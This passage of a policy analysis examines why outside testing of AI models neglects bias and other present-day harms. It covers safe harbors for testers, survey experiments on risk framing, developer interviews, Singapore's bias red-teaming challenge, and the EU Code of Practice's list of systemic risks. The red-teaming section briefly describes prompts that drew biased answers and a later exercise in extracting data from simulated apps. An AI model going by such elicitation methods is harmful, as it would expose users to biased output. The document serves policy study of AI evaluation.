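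In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had kept that promise, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor" to protect people who test AI in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue testers who follow agreed rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an open appeals process if it did. Testers would have to respect users' privacy and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep a vulnerability confidential for a fixed period, typically 90 days.

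Several companies already offered similar protection, but mainly for traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith. The proposal would extend protection to research on any flaw in a model, including biased or hateful output, and the company would no longer be the only judge of good faith. OpenAI added "academic model safety research" to its protections after seeing an early draft. Even so, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on the same review, concludes that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

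One worry is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who broke the law or the agreed rules would lose it. Universities or non-profits could also approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. But Longpre and colleagues recognize that a company could still choose only a few friendly partners. A company's promise also cannot protect a tester from prosecution, which is a particular concern with image generators because some images are illegal to create for any reason.

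An attempt to get legal protection specifically for research on bias failed in 2024. Jonathan Weiss had asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing the technical locks on copyrighted works. The exemption would have let researchers bypass these locks to study bias in generative AI and share their methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full.

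Perlmutter did not dispute the value of the research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she concluded that the problems came from companies' control of their online platforms rather than from Section 1201, and that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. In *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, Alger (2024) reports that she also reasoned that common techniques for testing AI don't break that law. Testers therefore have less to fear from Section 1201 than they had thought, but a company can still close their accounts.

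The newest proposal again relies on companies' consent. In January 2026, the security firm HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt. It builds on the firm's earlier protections for people who look for flaws in ordinary software. CyberScoop reports that it extends to AI safety and to unintended behavior that can affect security. An audit of hiring advice might not qualify, depending on how a company interprets those terms. A safe harbor makes testing a released product less risky, but it does not give the tester usage logs, training data or access to a model before launch.

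## Whether the framing causes the gap

Invited testers mostly examine severe risks, and several developers now publish less about bias than they once did. Neither fact shows that concern about catastrophe pushed work on other harms aside, because that depends on what would have happened without the concern. For example, hiring two virologists at an AI institute displaces other work if the institute would otherwise have hired two specialists in employment discrimination, but not if ministers provided the money only because they feared biological weapons.

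### Experiments on public concern

The only experiments on the question measured public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis" on 10,800 people in three online surveys. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. The two political scientists preregistered their hypotheses.

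Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential risks. Others read five about immediate risks or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

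The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk, increasing ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed relative to the control group.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
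|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first study's increase of 0.18 stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. That increase is evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because people who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

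Only the drop of 0.42 favors the hypothesis, and its adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third study found no such drop, and its published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall that large. But the third study wasn't an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and each person rated every statement, whereas people in the second study rated one statement of each kind, chosen at random.

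*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the study as proof that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes concluded more narrowly, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

The narrower reading is right, because public concern about one risk can rise without falling for the other, while institutions have to divide a limited budget and limited testing time between them. The experiments also did not sample the small group of officials, company managers and funders who decide what to test. The treatment was only five headlines, and by 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more exposure to such news.

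The results weaken one version of the critics' argument, that frightening headlines make voters care less about bias and so reduce the pressure on governments to act. But the third study also gives the critics some support. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. The British government nevertheless built its institute around severe risks and later ruled out work on bias, so public concern about present harms evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will test for them.

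### What people who build and test models say

Reuel and colleagues studied the decisions more directly. In the autumn of 2025 they held ten 45- to 90-minute interviews about why developers run and publish evaluations of social impact. Five interviewees worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil-society organization.

One of the company employees, who works on model design in the United States, said that bias gets reasonable consideration but is not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". This could mean that the company tests less for bias, or only that it publishes less about it. The coverage study counted published reports, so a developer that kept testing but stopped publishing would look the same as one that had stopped testing.

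Others blamed the methods. An academic said that bias depends heavily on context and that there are no evaluations for it, and a company evaluator in France said that new ones take a long time to design. The claim that there are no evaluations is literally false, because outsiders have published hundreds of results on bias. It makes more sense as a complaint that the existing tests are little help in judging bias in any particular use of a model.

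An academic interviewed in Canada described reputation as a reason both to test and to keep quiet. The academic said that companies report nothing about the environment because it has become a touchy subject and they don't want to look bad. But companies do test for toxic language, the academic said, because they worry that an offensive chatbot could damage their reputation. Biased treatment of different groups is less likely to cause that sort of scandal.

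The model designer gave the most general explanation, which was that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Reuel and colleagues quote no one blaming work on catastrophic risk, but this is only weak evidence against displacement. The interviewers recruited people through their professional contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking for an explanation. The interview guide listed time, legal risk, reputation and resources as possible barriers, but didn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities. Someone on a bias team may also never learn that a manager gave the team's next post to a biosecurity group. One non-profit interviewee did cite a shortage of research staff, and when staff are short, one kind of testing could crowd out another.

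### Five possible causes and what each predicts

The interviews suggest four causes besides displacement. Several could operate at once, but each would leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible cause | Pattern to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Displacement by catastrophic-risk work | Work on present harms falls where and when testing for catastrophe grows, and holds up elsewhere. |
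| Political climate | Reports get thinner on contested subjects, such as bias and the environment, after the politics change. |
| Weak methods | Coverage is poor from the start, at every kind of developer, and improves when someone invents a better test. |
| Reputation | Developers test for failures that would embarrass them and stay silent where any result looks bad. |
| Adoption and regulation | Developers test what customers ask about or the law requires. |

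The heavy testing for sensitive content, such as hate speech, is hard to reconcile with the idea that a focus on catastrophic risk simply displaces testing for present harms. Developers covered this present harm more consistently than anything else in the study. The model designer said that it gets especially intensive evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic, which also work extensively on catastrophic risk. Concern for reputation explains the heavy testing better, and so does ease of testing, since another company interviewee thought sensitive content was easier to define and measure than the other categories.

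The timing of the decline in environmental reporting also fits poorly with displacement. The average score had already fallen to 0.5 by the third quarter of 2023, so most of the drop came before the Bletchley summit that November. Weak methods can't explain the decline either, since developers had reported these impacts before. The remark about a touchy subject fits better, although the early averages cover few models.

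For bias, no single cause fits the timing of the changes in the average score. It fell from 0.87 in the second quarter of 2024 to 0.23 in the third, before the American election that November. The change of administration therefore can't have caused the fall, though political pressure may have started earlier. The score rebounded in the third quarter of 2025, when the new administration was in office and there was no sign that developers had lost interest in catastrophic risk. The changing mix of developers may explain much of both the fall and the rebound.

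### Developers with and without a focus on catastrophe

If displacement were the main cause, developers that do little about catastrophic risk should report more on bias than those that do a lot. The averages mostly show the opposite. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish frameworks for managing severe risks. On the study's scale of 0 to 3, Google scored 2.0 for its reporting on bias at release, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22. The average for all companies was 0.76. Stability AI, best known for image generators, scored 0 across eight releases, and Salesforce scored 0 across four.

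Wealth could explain the difference, because a large company can afford both kinds of testing and a small one may do neither. A rich company might still have done more on bias if it had worried less about weapons. Commercial pressure doesn't fully explain the difference either. Academic developers averaged 0.38 on bias and non-profits 0.50, and a statistical model that adjusted for other differences found no clear gap between these developers and industry.

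A better test would compare similar companies over time, some that adopted a catastrophic-risk framework and some that did not. Reuel and colleagues did not record which developers had frameworks. The three companies they single out for declining reports, Meta, Google and Anthropic, all have one now, as we would expect from displacement. But several developers with little interest in catastrophe started at or near zero, so their scores could barely fall. Without a suitable comparison group, the decline at the three companies could equally come from politics or reputation.

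### Institutes with a broader remit

Government bodies offer another comparison, because some Asian countries treat societal harms as part of AI safety. The clearest example is a test for cultural bias run in late 2024 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator that also promotes the digital economy, with the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries, and 308 people from seven countries later took part online. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 and two models with a stronger focus on languages other than English. The model companies had agreed to the exercise, so it was an invited evaluation, but the models were already available to the public.

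The organizers told participants to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the model. In the in-person round, trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses that participants flagged as biased. About 86 percent of the accepted cases took a single prompt. Flattering questions, such as which Chinese city is the richest or which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. Prompts in regional languages produced 69 percent of the accepted cases, although participants' fluency may have affected that share. The figures count only answers participants chose to submit, so they don't measure how often the models are biased.

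The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes the exercise as support for testing by the international network of AI institutes. In the next round, more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Redteaming Challenge* (2026). The focus had moved from bias to data leaks, which are also a present-day harm, so a subject can be replaced without any shift toward catastrophic risk.

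Japan has a broad formal remit, but much of the work it has set out is for others to do. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) is for developers and providers who evaluate their own systems. It covers fairness, misinformation and manipulation as well as the control of toxic output, according to the institute's summary (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The institute's partners are also building data and methods, including a dataset on disinformation in social media and research on fairer decision-making (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). These could help an outside tester, but they are not external evaluations of frontier models.

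India takes a similar approach, in which research institutions and companies take on projects for a central institute, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). In one of the government's projects, two outside organizations will evaluate gender bias in language models for agriculture, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting edge solutions*. Telecomlive's *Government tells IndiaAI developers to fix bias checks in AI models* reports that officials also told the developers of government-backed models to build in stress tests, and named caste, gender and religion among the sensitive subjects. These developers would be checking their own models.

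Singapore's exercise shows that a government body can choose to test for bias and that leading developers, including Anthropic, will agree to it. Britain's decision to leave bias out was therefore a choice about scope, not a result of developers refusing such tests. But the comparison doesn't show that catastrophic-risk framing caused that choice. Singapore, Japan and India have their own reasons to care about cultural bias. Their citizens use models that foreign companies built largely with other users in mind, and IMDA argues that most AI testing is centered on the West. The resources required also matter, as IMDA found human testing and review so demanding that it is looking for ways to automate them.

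In the United States, politics seems at least as important a cause of the gap as fear of catastrophe. Oduro recalls that Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the 2025 Paris summit. The reorganization of the American institute a few months later showed that a government can drop bias as a concern without adopting the language of catastrophic risk. An earlier change at the same institute fits the critics' account better. A proposed working group on society and technology became one on safety and security, and this happened while the institute was still committed to AI safety.

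### Following the money

The most direct test of displacement would track how much the same governments, foundations and companies budgeted over several years to test for each kind of harm. The existing map of who funds the evaluations in system cards shows where the money comes from, but not whether a grant for testing dangerous capabilities replaced one for testing bias.

Even a fall in spending on bias would not necessarily mean that catastrophic-risk framing had diverted the money. Oduro mentions a general reduction in American government funding for research. When the total shrinks, researchers who study discrimination can lose money without any of it going to testers of biological risks. Spending on severe risks can also grow without taking money from other work. For example, the Treasury might never have released Britain's initial £100 million if it had been meant for auditing hiring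 software.

The evidence doesn't establish that catastrophic-risk framing generally causes the gap by displacing work on other harms. Reputation, politics and commercial incentives explain more of the pattern in developers' own reporting, including the attention to hate speech and the early fall in environmental reporting. Displacement is plausible at government institutes, because they have limited staff and hire according to their remits. Showing that it happened would require evidence of what an institute planned to do before it narrowed its scope, such as posts for discrimination experts that it later gave to security specialists.

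Regulation complicates the contrast between displacement and the other causes, because the framing could widen the gap through the law without taking any testers away from testing for bias. This would happen if lawmakers who fear catastrophe required tests only for catastrophe and companies ran the tests that the law required. California's SB 53 could widen the gap in this way, but it took effect only in January 2026, after the interviews and the last releases in the coverage study.

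## The EU Code of Practice: how a list of risks sets what outsiders must test

The European Union has the best-documented example of a legal text shaping what outsiders test. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Between November 2024 and July 2025, independent experts appointed by the European Commission published three drafts and a final version. Discrimination was on the main list of risks in the first two drafts, but not in the third draft or the final code.

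Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this another way. Because signing is voluntary, the drafters had a reason to write terms that companies would accept. Meta still declined to sign the final version, arguing that it could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

### From six risks to four

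About 1,000 people attended the first meeting on the code in September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, and only 4 percent represented model developers, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. But developers also had separate workshops with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Laura Caroli, who wrote the article and had worked on the Act at the European Parliament, expected the most important discussions to take place in those workshops.

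The main list became shorter with each draft. The table gives the first draft's list as the law firm Latham & Watkins summarized it.

| Version | Main list of systemic risks | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Main list |
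| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Secondary list, "for potential consideration" |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | One of many examples that developers must draw on |

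At first, critics wanted the entry on discrimination to be broader. In comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) objected to limiting it to "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination. The "large-scale" limit could give low priority to small minorities, whom discrimination law most needs to protect. The "illegal" limit was a problem because it was unclear how that law applied to general-purpose models. The drafters kept both limits.

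The entry on discrimination in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have covered a biased hiring tool fairly well. Its examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the transfer of illegal discriminatory patterns to many products built on one model. The drafters' listed considerations for choosing risks included whether a risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities. They also included practical considerations, such as whether major international frameworks recognized the risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. Discrimination does well on the practical considerations, since researchers had been testing models for bias for years.

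In the third draft, the drafters removed the practical considerations and narrowed the main list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They moved discrimination to the secondary list, which already included privacy and child sexual abuse material, and argued that other laws dealt better with some of the risks left off the main list. Critics called the secondary list optional, but the European Commission's text required a developer to select a risk outside the main list if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. However, the developer decided whether a risk met those conditions.

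The drafters also said they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. In the joint letter that CDT published, civil-society groups replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Some, including Meta's and Google's, left out bias. If the drafters modeled the code on these frameworks, the developers' own choice of risks would become the legal standard for judging them.

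Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, went further and called the change a sign that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They reported that someone at a workshop had defended lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. That remark is evidence of concern about competitiveness, but not evidence that a company got discrimination removed. The drafters are also unlikely to have thought bias unimportant, since one of them, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, edited an international report on AI safety that covered bias and privacy among the risks of general-purpose models.

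### Capability or reach

The legal dispute is about how to read the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the Act. The definition has three parts:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
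3. It can spread at scale through the products and services that depend on the models.

The drafters treated the first part as a condition that every systemic risk must meet. A model's ability to break into a well-defended network meets it easily, because weaker models cannot do the same. A tendency to score women's résumés lower does not obviously meet it, because much simpler software has done that too. On this reading, having millions of users can make a risk more serious, but the risk is systemic only if it is also linked to advanced capabilities.

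The Act's lead negotiators for the Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council rejected this reading in a cross-party letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, published on March 25, 2025. They said that rights risks were systemic risks, and argued that the drafters had confused which models come under the strictest rules with which risks developers must assess. In their view, advanced capabilities or wide reach bring a model under those rules, and its developer then has to assess all the systemic risks it poses, including discrimination that results from widespread use.

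Several provisions of the Act supported the negotiators and civil-society groups. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions harmful bias and discrimination in its account of systemic risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues explain that lawmakers took the recital almost entirely from a G7 code of conduct that asks developers to pay attention to those harms. Article 51 lets the Commission apply the strictest rules to a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. As CDT noted, developers must also report serious incidents, which include violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

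Judging by statements from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its R1 model used too little computing power to come under the strictest rules automatically, but the Commission could still have included it because of its number of users. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues write that, under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the code without having to address the bias that researchers had found in R1.

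The drafters' reading fits the wording of Article 3(65) better. Reach appears only in the second part, as one reason an impact may be significant, not as an alternative to the first part. A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but can't override it, and the negotiators' account of what they meant isn't law. But the drafters' reading leaves the recital's mention of discrimination with little purpose. It also leaves unclear what a developer should assess if the Commission has singled out its model because of the model's reach.

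A third reading could reconcile the provisions. A risk might count as specific to advanced capabilities if those capabilities make it much larger, even if a smaller version already existed. For example, thousands of employers may let a highly capable model screen applicants because it reads résumés so well, and a single bias would affect all their decisions. CDT came close to this view in arguing that the most advanced models greatly amplify existing risks through their scale. The drafters had considered whether discrimination was specific to high-impact capabilities before putting it on the main list in December, so the definition can evidently be read in more than one way.

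The texts opposing the third draft are not fully independent of one another. Laura Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT, David Evan Harris signed the joint letter, and Caroli had spent ten years working for Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator. Their legal arguments don't depend on these ties, but the articles and letters should not count as separate evidence of what lawmakers intended.

### Why the list matters to outside testers

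The third draft strengthened the requirement for outside assessment, which now had to begin before a model's release. CDT welcomed this but objected that assessors were not required to look beyond the risks the developer had identified. The joint letter warned that this limit would undermine some of the benefits of independent assessment.

The groups also thought the draft changed the developer's task from investigating what might go wrong to selecting risks from a list. A developer that selected only the four compulsory risks could hire outside experts on viruses, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Those experts could do everything the code asked without testing for gender discrimination, for example by giving the model the same résumé under a man's and a woman's name.

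The groups also feared that developers would refuse to give European companies information about risks the developers had not selected. The maker of a hiring tool might then have to look for bias in the underlying model without knowing what the model's developer had found.

### How the final code identifies a risk

The critics won some changes in the final code. Under Measure 2.1, a risk can now qualify in two ways, and developers have to follow both.

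In the open route, the developer first lists risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer "will draw upon" a long set of examples, which includes non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. This wording is firmer than the third draft's "potential consideration". The developer must also take into account incidents, information about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or bodies it has endorsed for this purpose. The code names the international network of AI institutes as an example of such a body, so bias tests like Singapore's could in principle influence a European risk assessment.

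The developer then analyzes each risk on the list. Appendix 1.2 describes three "essential characteristics", which closely follow the three parts of the legal definition. The first is again that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The appendix lists reach separately as a "contributing" characteristic, along with speed and irreversibility. The drafters kept their reading of the law but softened the wording. The third draft had made specificity an explicit condition, whereas the characteristics now "inform" the developer's decision.

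Under the much simpler fixed route, every developer that signs the Code must treat the four risks named in Appendix 1.4 as systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer can't remove manipulation from the list by arguing that older models also manipulate people.

Once a risk qualifies by either route, the developer must describe how it could lead to harm, run evaluations, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable. For the four fixed risks, the developer must define measurable risk levels based mainly on what the model can do. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such levels don't suit that risk. This is a gain for the critics, because the third draft required risk levels only for the four fixed risks.

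### What outside evaluators must get, and when developers are exempt

Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's final text, both the developer's own staff and independent outsiders must evaluate the model for each identified risk. The outsiders need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, good information security and financial independence from the developer. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside testers have often had only a few days. The developer must explain to the AI Office why it chose the outside evaluators and send any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows.

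There are two exemptions. One applies if the developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with respect to a particular risk. The earlier model must have gone through the code's full process or been on the market before the code was published. The new model must not score higher on tests of general ability or of abilities relevant to the risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. This spares developers from repeating an expensive weapons test for a smaller version of the same model.

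The exemption works less well for discrimination, because bias is a tendency rather than an ability. A smaller model can score lower on every test of ability and still treat applicants less fairly. The developer must consider known differences in the models' tendencies, but a difference in bias may not be known if nobody has measured it.

Measure 3.5 covers testing after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe or safer" exemption also applies here. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not retaliate, in court or by technical means, against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user privacy and responsible disclosure. Developers normally cannot delay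 publication by more than 30 business days.

These protections resemble the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But the free access is for testing identified systemic risks, and the promise not to retaliate appears to cover only evaluators the developer has admitted. An academic who uses an ordinary account to test a model's hiring advice may get neither free access nor protection from retaliation.

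### Discriminatory output, step by step

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that many employers will use in hiring tools, and outsiders have found that earlier models gave women slightly but consistently lower scores. The table shows how the assessment could leave out this risk.

| Step | What the developer has to do | How discriminatory output can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List possible risks | Draw on examples that include non-discrimination | It is hard to justify leaving it out here. |
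| 2. Decide which are systemic | Consider the three essential characteristics | The developer concludes that weaker models discriminate too, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. |
| 3. Evaluate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable | Test the model and apply criteria that the developer has set and justified | The developer sets a generous limit for differences in scores. |
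| 4. Bring in outside evaluators | Appoint qualified people and give them access | One of the two exemptions applies. |
| 5. Monitor the released model | Give independent evaluators access for each identified risk | The "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies. |

The second step matters most, because a risk that fails there does not reach the later steps. The developer can rule out bias at this step by arguing that it is nothing new, without denying that its model is biased. Someone on its staff could argue the opposite, on the grounds that employers will hand over whole hiring decisions only to a model this capable. The code initially leaves that choice to the developer, and concluding that the risk is not systemic takes less work.

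The developer's report to the AI Office must describe how it assessed risks of the five broad types, so officials can question a weak argument for leaving out discrimination. The public may learn much less, because developers must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and a summary need not explain why a risk failed at the second step.

Discrimination can also come back into the risk assessment after a model's release. If a developer learns that its model has led to a violation of EU law protecting fundamental rights, it normally has 15 days to report the incident, and it must consider such incidents when it next identifies risks. This could work well for discrimination that causes a scandal, but less well for a slight bias that nobody reports.

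### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties under the Act began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

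Few staff are available for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, whereas the code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

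The drafters asked the Commission to make clear that the duties applied only to risks specific to the frontier, but the Commission may not share this narrow reading of the law. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports its announcement that developers of the most advanced models have to deal with "threats to fundamental rights" as well as cyber risks, manipulation and loss of control. A news report of an announcement is weak evidence of a legal position, and this one doesn't mention weapons. Critics could still cite it if a developer leaves discrimination out.

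Anyone can now complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach within its exclusive authority, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The same article reports a new ban, from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. Both harms are on the drafters' secondary list, and lawmakers dealt with them by banning certain systems rather than by adding to the risks that model developers must test for. Lawmakers also postponed the rules for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027, although the drafters had relied on the Act's chapters on AI systems to deal with some of the risks left off the main list.

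The clearest proof that the open route works would be a developer's published framework or model report that names a rights risk, or an evaluation commissioned by the AI Office on a harm outside the four compulsory risks. The start of enforcement doesn't show that either exists. Two templates by the testing organization METR show how easily the narrower reading can carry over into practice. The first, based on the code's third draft, listed the four compulsory risks as the known unacceptable ones. The second, which METR (2025) based mainly on the final code, is for a hypothetical developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". METR doesn't present either template as its ideal framework, and a real developer could add discrimination to the risks it covers.

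The code's list of risks binds the companies that sign the code, but not the AI Office, which enforces the Act. If the office adopts the wider reading of systemic risk, it can ask why a developer left out discrimination, or evaluate the model itself.

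## Which of these harms a test of a model can detect

If the AI Office did order a test for discrimination, its evaluators would have to work out how much a model's answers reveal about how employers treat applicants. Both sides of the wider dispute make assumptions about where harms show up, and each side is right about only some harms. Critics who want testers with early access to examine bias, information harms and labor harms assume that those harms would show up in the model. People who would divide the work assume that they show up mainly in products and workplaces, whereas the danger of a cyberattack lies in the model itself.

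### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sorted evaluations into three layers, each of which takes in more of an AI system's surroundings. All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and all of them later contributed to the review of gaps in testing by Rauh and colleagues. They illustrate the layers with misinformation:

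- Capability evaluations examine the AI system and its parts on their own. A tester might measure how often a chatbot states something false.
- Human interaction evaluations examine what happens to the people who use it. A tester might study whether readers believe the false statement and whether a warning label helps.
- Systemic impact evaluations examine society, the economy and the environment. A researcher might study whether people come to trust the news less.

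The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to assess each component separately and add up the results. That approach doesn't suit systems in which people and software can interact in many ways, because the interaction may cause harm even when no part is faulty. Testers can work on all three layers at once. Some harms are too small to detect in a single conversation but matter across millions of users.

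Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the evaluations available in October 2023. They found 83 on stereotypes, toxic language and the misrepresentation of groups. Fourteen of these covered the link between occupations and two genders, and six covered only that. The tests of discriminatory bias they examined mostly covered gender or skin color and left out age, religion, disability and social class.

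Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which may tell recipients about an urgent deadline and ask them to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, not the text, and the model has no access to that page. A developer could therefore prevent phishing only by making the model refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defenses elsewhere, such as in the software that scans incoming mail.

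This argument is awkward for people who want model testers to handle severe risks and others to handle discrimination. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, including hacking and biological weapons, and say the argument applies "less strongly" to bias. They also think studying models makes sense where people rely on flawed answers, for example about an election. On their view, some present-day harms suit model-level tests better than some catastrophic ones do.

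*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that their claim is too sweeping because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They want testers to use models as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, as AISI did with its simulated company network. AISI's work showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the network, but it could not show whether anyone will use the model to break into a hospital, which depends on the attacker, the safeguards and the hospital's defenses.

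For both catastrophic and present-day harms, a model test detects an ability or a tendency, but the harm also depends on other things. The useful way to compare harms is by how much a tester still has to find out after testing the model.

### Discrimination

The usual test of a model for discrimination is a paired test, in which testers submit, for example, the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's. The two versions differ only in a cue to the person's group, so a consistent difference in scores must come from that cue. Testers use thousands of pairs because a model may score the same résumé differently on two attempts. Economists have long tested employers in the same way, by sending them fictitious applications.

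The cue can also be a dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models matching texts in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race. The models linked the African American English texts to more negative stereotypes, and were more likely to give their writers less prestigious jobs or to recommend convicting them of a crime. When asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more favorable answers. Training on human feedback had improved these direct answers but left the prejudice against the dialect in place. The results are dated, since the newest model in the study was GPT-4, but they showed that a test using one cue can miss a bias that another cue reveals.

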